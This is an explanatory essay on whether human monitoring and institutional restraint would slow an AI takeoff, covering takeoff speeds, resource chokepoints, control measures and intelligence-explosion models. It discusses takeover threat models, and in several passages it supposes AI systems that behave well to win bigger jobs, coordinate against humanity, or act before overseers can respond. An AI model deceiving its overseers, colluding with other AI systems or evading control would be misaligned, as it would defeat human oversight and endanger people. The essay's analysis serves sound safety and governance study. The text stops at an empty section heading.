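# Would humans monitor and restrain advanced AI during its rise, and would that slow a takeoff?

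## What is the argument, and what is a takeoff?

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far more capable than humans. Guesses about how long it would take range from minutes to centuries, and a longer takeoff would give people more time to react. In the fastest scenarios, one AI system goes from weak to dominant while no one else reacts. The company that built it doesn't switch it off, no court freezes the system's money, no government intervenes, and no rival AI system obstructs it.

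An obvious objection to that picture is that people would be watching such a machine and would push back, so its rise would take much longer than the scenario allows or would fail altogether. Those who worry about fast takeoffs answer that people might miss what was happening, push back too late, lack the means to stop the machine, or leave it alone because it was making them rich. Restraint here means anything people or institutions do that limits what an AI can do or how fast AI improves, from a safety team's veto to a treaty.

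### Fast, moderate and slow

The usual classes of takeoff come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sorts them by duration. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's guide for an online reading group on the book, lists them as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries), which leaves weeks unclassified. The duration is measured from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in practically every kind of thinking.

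A slow takeoff would span whole careers and many elections. Legislatures could pass laws and then fix the bad ones, and developers who found a flaw in their safety methods could correct it before AI became much more powerful, a benefit that the French AI safety centre CeSIA stresses in its textbook. In a moderate takeoff, Bostrom thought, people could use their existing institutions and security measures but would have little time to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, people would have no time to deliberate and could rely only on protections already in place.

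Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to estimate the benefits of the extra time. Safety researchers who work years ahead don't know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work won't apply. In a slow takeoff they could see that form, which might make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also spread, and could bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Competitors would have time to catch up with the leader, which would preserve roughly the existing balance of power for longer. The multiples are guesses, but it is hard to see why a slow takeoff would have the opposite effects.

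Other writers draw the lines elsewhere, which has caused a good deal of confusion. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeoff of several months as fast and one of several years as slow. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead of duration. On Christiano's definition, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets beside Bostrom's, a takeoff is slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. So a two-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition, slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, and may or may not be slow by Christiano's. Bostrom's durations are the ones to keep in mind because they are the easiest to check against a calendar.

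### Explosion, advantage, misalignment

Most fast scenarios rely on an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress that happens because AI does the research that improves AI. The idea is old. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that outdid every human at intellectual activities would therefore outdo them at designing machines, and the machine it designed would be a better designer still. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Bostrom gave a name, crossover, to the point past which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work and no longer from work that others do on it. (Bostrom's growth formula, effort divided by difficulty, makes the speed depend on how both change.)

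An intelligence explosion is alarming because of the lead it might give. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that nobody else can stop its holder, which could be a government or a company, from doing as it wishes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect the first actor with superintelligence to keep control of it and to neutralise everyone else's defences using few resources.

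The holder could also be the AI itself, if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If AI systems gain control over human affairs and humans cannot take it back, the result is usually called a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a badly specified objective or human misuse can produce dangerous behaviour without any malice on the AI's part.

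### Ability and power

An AI can become more capable without becoming more powerful. Its capability is what it could do if people let it. Its power depends on money, machines, access to other people's systems, and people who carry out its instructions. People in the debate often confuse the two, so one side may use "takeoff" to mean a rise in capability while the other means a rise in power.

Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that much of the present disagreement about AI risk comes from different expectations about takeoff speed. Many people who aren't especially worried now expect human-level AI quite soon, but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Cotra measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each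 calendar year would bring once AI can do all the thinking that scientists and engineers do in such fields. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months with little visible effect on the physical world, then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI's self-improvement requires automated factories as well as software, so physical signs appear earlier and the change takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

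Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures takeoff by what AI could do rather than by how much it is used. It estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. A company might have such an AI running in its data centre for a year before any office used it.

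Either of the two speeds can exceed the other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes rapid progress inside laboratories alongside slow spread through the economy, which would leave outsiders knowing little about what the systems can do until companies release them. Power could also grow faster than ability, if people put an AI that isn't especially clever in charge of important things.

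Restraint can slow either the growth of an AI's ability or its gain of power. A company that makes its AI wait for human approval before training a successor slows the growth of ability. A bank that freezes an AI's account slows its gain of power without changing its ability. An argument about one kind of slowdown may not apply to the other. For example, planning law can delay a robot factory for years without delaying the development of a new algorithm.

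### The objection as a chain of premises

James Fodor came close to a full statement of the objection in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018). Fodor reads Bostrom as needing a fast takeoff because it leaves existing institutions no time to get in the AI's way. But neither money nor intelligence lets anyone brush aside courts and bureaucracies in an afternoon, Fodor replies. An AI could ignore them only once it had the strength to defy governments, and it would need considerable time to build that strength. Spelled out, with the parts that other writers supply, the argument runs:

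1. Before an AI can hold a decisive strategic advantage, it must pass through a period in which it is dangerous but people could still stop it.
2. During that period developers, companies, courts, states or rival AI systems would notice the danger.
3. They would have the means to restrain the AI.
4. They would act before the period ended.
5. They would be willing to act, even at a cost to themselves.
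6. So the AI's rise would take longer than in a world that stood still, or it would fail.

The "or" in the last line covers a large difference. On the weak conclusion the rise takes longer. On the strong conclusion it fails.

The weak conclusion is easy to establish, at least against Bostrom's fast class. A takeoff no longer takes minutes or days if one unavoidable step has to wait a month for human approval. Pushing a takeoff into the slow class is much harder, since that would take decades of delay. And an AI that needs three years instead of three days can still end up in charge. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes that case for a gradual takeoff in which no single power dominates. Brian Tomasik had made a related point in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), arguing that an AI of merely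 human ability that spread copies of itself over the internet might be able to take control of infrastructure without an intelligence explosion.

Delay still supports the strong conclusion because each extra month gives people more time to notice and act, but it doesn't show that anyone would.

### Four conditions for restraint

For restraint to stop a dangerous AI, people must notice the danger, have the means to act, act in time, and be willing to.

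Someone has to notice that a particular system is dangerous, not just impressive. If the progress happens inside one laboratory, its staff may be the only people able to do so. The means of restraint include legal authority as well as technical control. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its files.

To act in time, humans must respond before the AI becomes unstoppable. Their response time runs from the first sign of danger to effective action, and covers detection, understanding, decision and execution. If a government needs six months to respond and the AI becomes unstoppable in three, the government fails even if it does everything else right. Humans must also be willing to act, and the people best placed to restrain an AI have a reason not to if it earns them a fortune or keeps their army ahead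 of its enemy.

Critics of the objection deny one or more of these. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay by one writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects a series of assurances that optimists tend to give. Optimists say people will keep AI out of crucial systems or keep control of it there. If it starts to act on its own in ways nobody understands, people will remove it at the right moment, even if they must shut down parts of the power grid. The essay argues that AI will not need to seize control because people will gladly give it control, so it mainly denies that people would be willing to restrain AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put more emphasis on means and time in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare controlling superintelligence to a very difficult space mission, except that, as Adler explains in a review, nobody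 can pay for a second attempt after a failure.

The strong conclusion holds only if all four conditions do. To use invented numbers, if each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The conditions are surely not independent, though, because a frightening accident that everybody sees would also make governments more willing to act and quicker to do so.

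The AI also faces obstacles. Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, the trade-offs in attempting a takeover become much more complicated.

### The dispute from 1965 to 2026

Good had already written that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

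The modern debate took shape in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued at length on a blog they shared and later in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. People still call it the Foom debate, after a slang word for a very sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could quickly outgrow the world's ability to control it. Hanson doubted that any one project would get so far ahead of the others, but his view still allowed for rapid change, since he thought machine intelligence might make the economy double in size within months. Yudkowsky restated his case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), starting from Good's passage.

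In May 2014 Tomasik, who had long leaned towards Yudkowsky's view, endorsed a "soft takeoff", in which many parts of society adjust to AI one step at a time. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk already contains much of the monitoring objection. It argues that developers would know their system's performance numbers in detail, and that narrower AI systems would help people respond to a rogue one. In a book published the same year, Bostrom instead considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely and a slow one possible. Grace, in a reader's guide to the chapter, judged its case for faster takeoffs weak.

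More sceptical essays appeared over the following years. Vinding collected dozens of them in *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (2017), including work by Hanson, Tomasik, Christiano and Fodor, and kept adding to the list until 2023. Vinding warned that some of these writers did not think a sudden takeoff extremely unlikely, only less likely than other outcomes. Fodor returned to the subject in *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* (2022), this time including asset freezes, blockades and sanctions among the obstacles an AI would face.

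By 2025 there were recognisable camps. Besides the dominance doctrine, Amadori and colleagues identify an extinction doctrine, that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence, and a replacement doctrine, that AI will take over much human work without overturning the existing order. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, became the best-known argument for gradual change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, raises the possibility that a century of technological progress could happen in a few years, forcing people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records the monitoring objection in nearly its simplest form. The objection is that people will build advanced AI step by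 step and add safeguards as they go, so society will have time to observe, debate and respond unless takeoff is fast.

The split persists in 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that an explosion would leave less time to respond, weaken human oversight and erode checks on power, though it allows that in digital fields such as cybersecurity, defences might speed up along with threats. Among the doubters, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that a fast takeoff needs both a short timescale and a large advantage from intelligence, which are hard to combine in the physical world. In its easiest scenario, intelligence speeds up the work by a factor of only 1.8, because even random trial and error finds good moves quickly.

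Sienicki and Sienicki take a more conditional view. They compare the growth of AI's capabilities with the growth of people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt AI, and ask whether institutions can recognise a dangerous process in time to stop it. If capabilities grow faster, the gap widens. They add that this does not necessarily mean control has failed, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be.

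## What could people and institutions do to stop an AI from gaining power?

An AI that set out to gain power would need things that belong to other people, who could refuse to provide almost any of them. It would need computers and electricity to run, money to buy anything, and land, permits, machinery and workers to build anything. Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* adds maintenance, raw materials, training for the AI's employees, and teams of lawyers to write contracts and lobby governments.

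### Who controls what an AI would need

| What the AI needs | Who controls it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Its developer, data-centre owners, electricity companies, chip makers | End the run, cancel the account, cut the power, stop selling chips |
| Money | Banks, payment companies, courts, finance ministries | Refuse an account, freeze assets, impose sanctions |
| Legal permission | Licensing bodies, planning authorities, courts | Refuse or revoke a permit, order a halt |
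| Factories and laboratories | Their owners, suppliers, safety inspectors, customs officers | Turn down an order, stop a shipment, close the site |
| Human helpers | The helpers themselves, their employers, the police | Refuse instructions, dismiss staff, prosecute |

States can also use force. Police can enter a data centre, and an army can destroy one.

Computing power is the most important resource to cut off because an AI can't run without it even briefly, whereas it can keep running with a frozen bank account. Cutting it off is also quick, since a developer can end a run in minutes, while a court order might take days and international sanctions months. But this works only on computers whose owners cooperate, and an open-weight model may be running on computers that belong to thousands of different owners.

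An AI's money is easier to block than it looks, because an AI isn't a legal person. Its money has to sit in an account that belongs to a human or company, and a court can give orders to the owner. Fodor argued in 2022 that an AI could escape asset freezes if it controlled its own territory, but would then face blockades. Fodor compared the AI to Vladimir Putin, who still has great trouble imposing his will on his neighbours despite having power that any AI would struggle to match.

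Fodor also doubted that an AI could attract enough human helpers, arguing that Napoleon and Genghis Khan had followers because of their presence and their record, which would be hard for an AI to imitate by text or video. If it used a human front man, it would depend on that person. But an AI could recruit helpers without charisma by paying them wages, as most employers do.

An AI with large ambitions would need everything in the table, so being refused any one item could delay it. But it would need only one willing supplier of each. For example, freezing an account at a bank in one country would achieve little unless banks elsewhere did the same.

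### Keeping capability from turning into power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that people could keep control by such means. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and think it matters far more than intelligence. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge.

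People who fear superintelligence imagine that an AI will gain power as it becomes more capable, and that this power will end human control. They doubt that anyone could keep a very capable AI from becoming powerful, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making sure the AI has aims that people can accept. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but want to stop those capabilities from turning into power.

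They think this is feasible because they don't expect AI to be much more capable than people who themselves use AI. Humans are slow, but in most work that doesn't matter. Where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. (They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, which would otherwise be a serious gap in the argument.)

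Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose that a human approve everything an AI does. The human would end up as a rubber stamp, or the company would lose to a competitor that skipped the checks. Nor would they leave every safety decision to the AI. They prefer methods that lie between those extremes, many of which engineers already use:

- Audits check, before release and at intervals afterwards, whether a system does what it is supposed to do.
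- Monitoring follows the system while it works, so that a person can step in when its behaviour departs from what they expected.
- Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, for example by making it follow a simple fixed rule.
- Circuit breakers stop it automatically when some measurement crosses a limit. Stock markets got new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.
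- Least privilege, a principle from computer security, gives each user or program only the access that its task requires. An AI that books hospital appointments doesn't need to see the payroll.

They add that designers can make an AI's actions reversible and simpler, more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers now spend a lot of their time supervising machines.

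Narayanan and Kapoor think companies would keep AI under control mostly because it is profitable. A badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and a system has to do well at unimportant jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" broke traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Regulators would add pressure too. The self-driving car company Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. If an AI is misaligned anyway, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as better-protected infrastructure and the financial controls that already surround large decisions.

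Cars are a favourable example, though, because when one hits a pedestrian, people can see what happened and whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the algorithms do and regulators have been slow. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission in an argument about power.

Good behaviour in small jobs proves little if the AI is behaving well to get bigger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a system they suspect and use other AI to help detect deception. Being able to look inside is an advantage, but its value depends on how well developers understand what they find.

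### The case for alignment as well

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the fast-takeoff scenario AI 2027, published a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group agrees that control matters early on, while AI is close to human level. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through. The group also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it doesn't think AI will stop at that level.

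The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all attackers into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everybody else. A good password stops everybody else, but nothing stops the Mossad. Ordinary computer security assumes that you know which people and programs are on your side, that no attacker will spend a state's resources on you, and that the attacker can't overturn the legal system that protects you. A hostile superintelligence could break all of these assumptions. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. Similarly, developers would need to make sure that the AI wasn't hostile to begin with.

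I don't think the comparison is an argument against control, since spy agencies also lock up their files and limit what each officer can see.

Access limits alone are a weak defence against an insider who is both hostile and very able. The disagreement is therefore about how much more capable AI will become than people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the world they describe, so both sides could be right about different years.

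### Factories, permits and experiments

Some obstacles would remain even if nobody tried to stop the AI. Fodor points out that better technology can speed up construction only after somebody has built it. Even with a brilliant design for a factory, an AI would first have to build the machine tools to make the parts, using existing, slow methods. Fodor thinks the whole process would take years or even decades. In 2022 Fodor added the examples of the F-35 fighter, which took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, which took about ten years to build and fit out.

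These figures are a poor guide to the minimum because they include much human argument about budgets and specifications. A commenter on Fodor's 2018 essay raised a different objection, that tiny self-replicating machines could start from almost nothing and multiply within days. Fodor answered that an AI would still need laboratories to develop them. Nobody has built such machines, and they may not be possible.

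A better reply is that the AI may not have to build much itself. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky expects humans to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. Companies would build the data centres and robot factories, and their lawyers would get the permits. Fodor's delays would still apply, but many of them would be over before anyone saw a reason to object.

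Experiments also take time. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer models research as a search through a pool of hypotheses, of which only a fraction *r* are productive. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it goes straight to the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis at each step is therefore:

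β + (1 − β) × *r*

A clever agent's speed relative to a less clever one is its chance divided by the other's. Suppose β is 0.9 for the clever agent and 0.1 for the other. If half the hypotheses are productive, the clever agent is only about 1.7 times as fast (0.95 ÷ 0.55). If one in a hundred is productive, it is about 8.3 times as fast (0.901 ÷ 0.109). Its advantage never exceeds 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare productive hypotheses become.

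A test takes the same time whoever runs it. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

Luuk then made some steps wait for authorisation. In the digital version, the clever agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. To see why, suppose the clever agent needs 10 days of tests and the ordinary one needs 90, and both must wait 30 days for a permit. The clever agent now takes 40 days and the ordinary one 120, so the advantage falls from nine times to three. The clever agent still finishes 80 days earlier, but people have 30 more days to react.

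The ceiling of 9 comes from the values Luuk chose for β, not from measurements of any real AI. More importantly, intelligence in the model only helps an agent choose from a fixed pool. A very good scientist also thinks of hypotheses that nobody else would have put in the pool, and designs one experiment that replaces ten. The AI Futures Project makes a related point, that the amount of experience needed depends on the learner. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, but some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel.

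Bostrom thought a superintelligence might work out a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replied that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. Some delay for experiments does seem unavoidable, since a trial that follows patients for a year takes a year. But this delay protects people only if the AI needs new physical technology to do enough damage.

### One AI against everybody else

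A lone AI would also have to outpace the rest of the world, which would be improving too. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, argued that individual minds tend to get stuck. People settle into habits, and the learning programs of the time all stopped improving. The scientific community doesn't get stuck in the same way, because some maverick eventually tries a different approach. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement would require a whole community of AI systems, each as able as a research scientist, and that this would slow any takeoff.

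In 2008 Hall added an economic argument. While one AI works on its own software, the rest of the economy is working on similar software. The AI would do better to specialise in whatever it does best and buy the rest. To pull ahead alone, it would have to improve faster than everybody else put together. An AI that relied on trade would also depend on its partners, who could stop trading with it.

Hall recognised a weakness in this. AI systems could share ideas with each other much faster than with humans, so a sudden takeoff might still happen once enough of them were connected. Hall's forecast that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, also now looks wrong. The AI Futures Project reports that by 2025 Microsoft's chief executive was saying that AI wrote 30% of the company's code.

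Karnofsky gives a reason to think Hall's community could appear almost overnight. Because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies would not need to be cleverer than a capable human to pose a threat. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and thinks we would be right to worry about such people.

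The estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036 and that a copy is cheap to run. Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies work together against humanity, and leaves why they would do so to later essays. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively objects that the scenario leaves out geopolitics and the general messiness of the world. Rival governments would presumably take an interest in a company that suddenly had several hundred million AI scientists.

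People would have AI of their own. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman say the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term plans and humans who use AI for short-term tasks, meaning work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI firm to have little advantage, because the world is chaotic and, as with weather, even a superb forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb beyond a short time ahead.

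Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Men who later ran large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored about 1.2. They reason that if raw intelligence were the key to long-term strategy, top executives should be the most intelligent group. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only the human range of intelligence and boards don't choose executives by test score.

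If they are right, people could rely more on prevention, such as software mathematically proven to be secure, and on deterrence. Deterrence should work on companies and human helpers, who have something to lose, but it is much less clear whether it would work on an AI.

Chess is an awkward precedent for Barak and Edelman's argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs regularly beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that major tournaments for these teams seem to have died out after the programs improved again, presumably because the humans no longer contributed anything. One reader pointed out that an AI would need only one long-term strategy that worked, so it isn't enough to show that most would fail. Their argument also relied on the limited success of reinforcement learning (training by reward) outside games, but developers have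 since used reinforcement learning to train language models for long and open-ended tasks.

People must also be able to trust their own AI, because a balance of power among many AI systems protects humans only if some of those systems stay on the human side. In Karnofsky's worst case, the systems that people turn to for help are coordinating with the others.

### When an AI acts only through computers

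Many of these measures are less effective against an AI that never needs a factory, because there is no building for a planning authority to refuse and no shipment for customs officers to inspect. Software experiments can run in seconds, and thousands can run at once. Luuk accepts that this is the main exception to the argument about experiments, and that control and knowledge limits fail if an agent gets past them and acts before anyone can respond, for example by transferring money at machine speed.

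Most of the measures that still work are ones people set up beforehand. Least privilege gives an AI only the access its task requires, and a circuit breaker can stop it without waiting for people to decide. Luuk recommends "physics in the loop", which means making the most important digital actions depend on something physical, such as a key that a person must turn, or on approval from several people. Ending the AI's run also works if somebody does it soon enough. A court order or new law would probably come too late to stop a single fast action, but either could stop a company from repeating it.

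An AI that found a flaw in a system would still need the information and access to exploit it, and would have to finish before the defenders responded. Whether it could do all that depends on the particular system, so engineers can make it harder. Control may therefore be worthwhile even if, as some people believe, every complicated system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find, though Luuk concedes that control would ultimately be futile in that case and only alignment would be left.

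### When people can't do without it

An off switch is less useful when essential services depend on the AI. If one AI ran a country's payments, hospital records and power grid, its developer could still shut it down in minutes, but that might cause a disaster, so people would be afraid to do it.

The AI Futures Project thinks people will quickly hand over important work to AI, because the speed of adoption depends on the most eager users rather than the most careful ones. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

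Both sets of figures are old, and neither measures dependence on AI. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan could manage without it tomorrow, but a hospital that uses AI for its records couldn't if it had dismissed its records staff and thrown away the paper forms. To be able to turn the AI off, the hospital would need a fallback that it had practised, and enough separation between systems to turn off one without losing the rest.

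Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a single AI agent controlling almost every consumer device, and they recommend resilience and decentralisation. With several suppliers, a country could switch off one company's AI and move its work to another's. This would help a great deal if only one system failed, but much less if the suppliers had all built on the same model or the replacement had the same fault.

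## How much would human involvement slow AI's own improvement?

Freezing an AI's money or refusing it a permit slows its gain of power. To slow the growth of its abilities, people have to limit the research that produces them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a simple formula for how quickly such research improves a system:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort spent on improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of making the next improvement. If a team's problem becomes twice as hard, its progress halves unless it puts in twice the effort.

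Restraint can lower optimisation power, the top of the fraction, or raise recalcitrance, the bottom. A developer lowers optimisation power by giving its AI fewer computers for research or by keeping some of the research for people. It raises recalcitrance by ruling out the easiest way to improve a model, perhaps because that method would make the model's reasoning impossible to read. A compulsory wait reduces optimisation power to zero while it lasts.

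After the crossover point, the system supplies most of its own optimisation power, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom thought this could make progress very fast, based partly on the claim that computer hardware had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. Harris's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* reports the philosopher David Thorstad's reply that the effort was far from constant. By one leading estimate, the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up only by using vastly more money and labour. Thorstad adds that exponentially better hardware has brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction.

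This is good evidence that recalcitrance rises. It doesn't show whether AI labour would rise faster, since chip makers could never copy their engineers.

### Effort, difficulty and r

Growth economists use a similar formula, with terms that researchers can estimate from data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI published in September 2026 with 21 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic, relies on a version that comes to this:

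growth rate of software quality = E^λ ÷ A^β

A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much a fixed set of computers can do with it. E is the amount of research labour, whether human or AI. λ (lambda) shows how much extra labour helps. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) shows how quickly further gains become harder to find. (β and r have different meanings here from those in Luuk's model of research.)

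Suppose only people do research and their number stays the same. Then E stays constant while A rises, so growth slows. With β at 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the next three would take 9, 18 and 36 months.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Better software lets the same computers run more automated researchers, so E grows in step with A, and the growth rate changes in proportion to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

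r = λ ÷ β

The parameter r is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. At r = 2, doubling the effort yields four times as many automated researchers, so the next doubling takes less time. At r = 0.5, it yields only 1.4 times as many, so the next doubling takes longer.

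The acceleration depends on AI being able to do the work of scarce human experts. If every project had to wait for one of a few hundred such experts, research labour would stop growing as AI improved, and doubling times would lengthen again, however large λ was.

### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r from historical data on three fields of AI research. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, and on average λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. At those averages, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

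The first doubling of training efficiency takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of the doubling time from software improvements alone. The next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so it could start and finish between the meetings of a committee that met once a month.

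This calculation starts from the day AI does all AI research. It also assumes that r stays constant, that computing power and data never run short, and that a more capable model counts as proportionally more researchers, which the paper acknowledges is questionable. The paper expresses more confidence in its estimate of the labour available, which is that one leading company's computers could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers if AI of expert ability cost no more to run than today's.

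The estimates of r are uncertain. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last, for language models, lies wholly above 1. The estimates may be too high because companies were also buying far more computing power in those years, which may account for some of the progress. But most of them leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which may make them too low.

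The 17 months also depend on λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is odd, since other modellers usually cap λ at 1, reasoning that researchers get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and the same r, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months. With r at only 1.07 and λ still at 1, it takes more than seven years.

### What else could slow it down

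Chan and colleagues list four frictions. One is diminishing returns, which r already includes.

Another is computing power (the paper groups data with it), because researchers need computers to test ideas. If the experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. They might have to grow because some of the most important inventions in AI, including the transformer design behind today's language models, show their benefits only at large scale, so automated researchers with small budgets might not recognise the next one (Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, 2026). Data could run short too, since the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models already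 get round this by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that work.

The other two frictions are tasks that AI can't yet do and processes that simply take time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of that wait by improving an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

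People can add to both by keeping tasks for themselves and by making AI wait. Waiting matters because it affects what Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the generation time, which is the time from one AI to the better AI it helps to build. In the smooth equations, an r above 1 sends progress towards infinity at a definite date, but Ord proves that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into a year.

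A compulsory approval period sets a minimum time for each generation of AI. Suppose each generation is twice as good as the last. If each takes at least one month, a year allows at most 12 generations, which would make AI 4,096 times as good. If each takes at least three months, a year allows at most four, which would make it 16 times as good.

Such a rule limits how often AI improves but not how much it improves each time, so a developer allowed only four generations a year has a strong incentive to make each jump as big as it can. Ord worries about big jumps because they give society no chance to learn from the harm that weaker systems do. A limit on the gain per month, which Ord also mentions, would be tighter, but people would first have to agree on how to measure the gain.

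### When some research stays human

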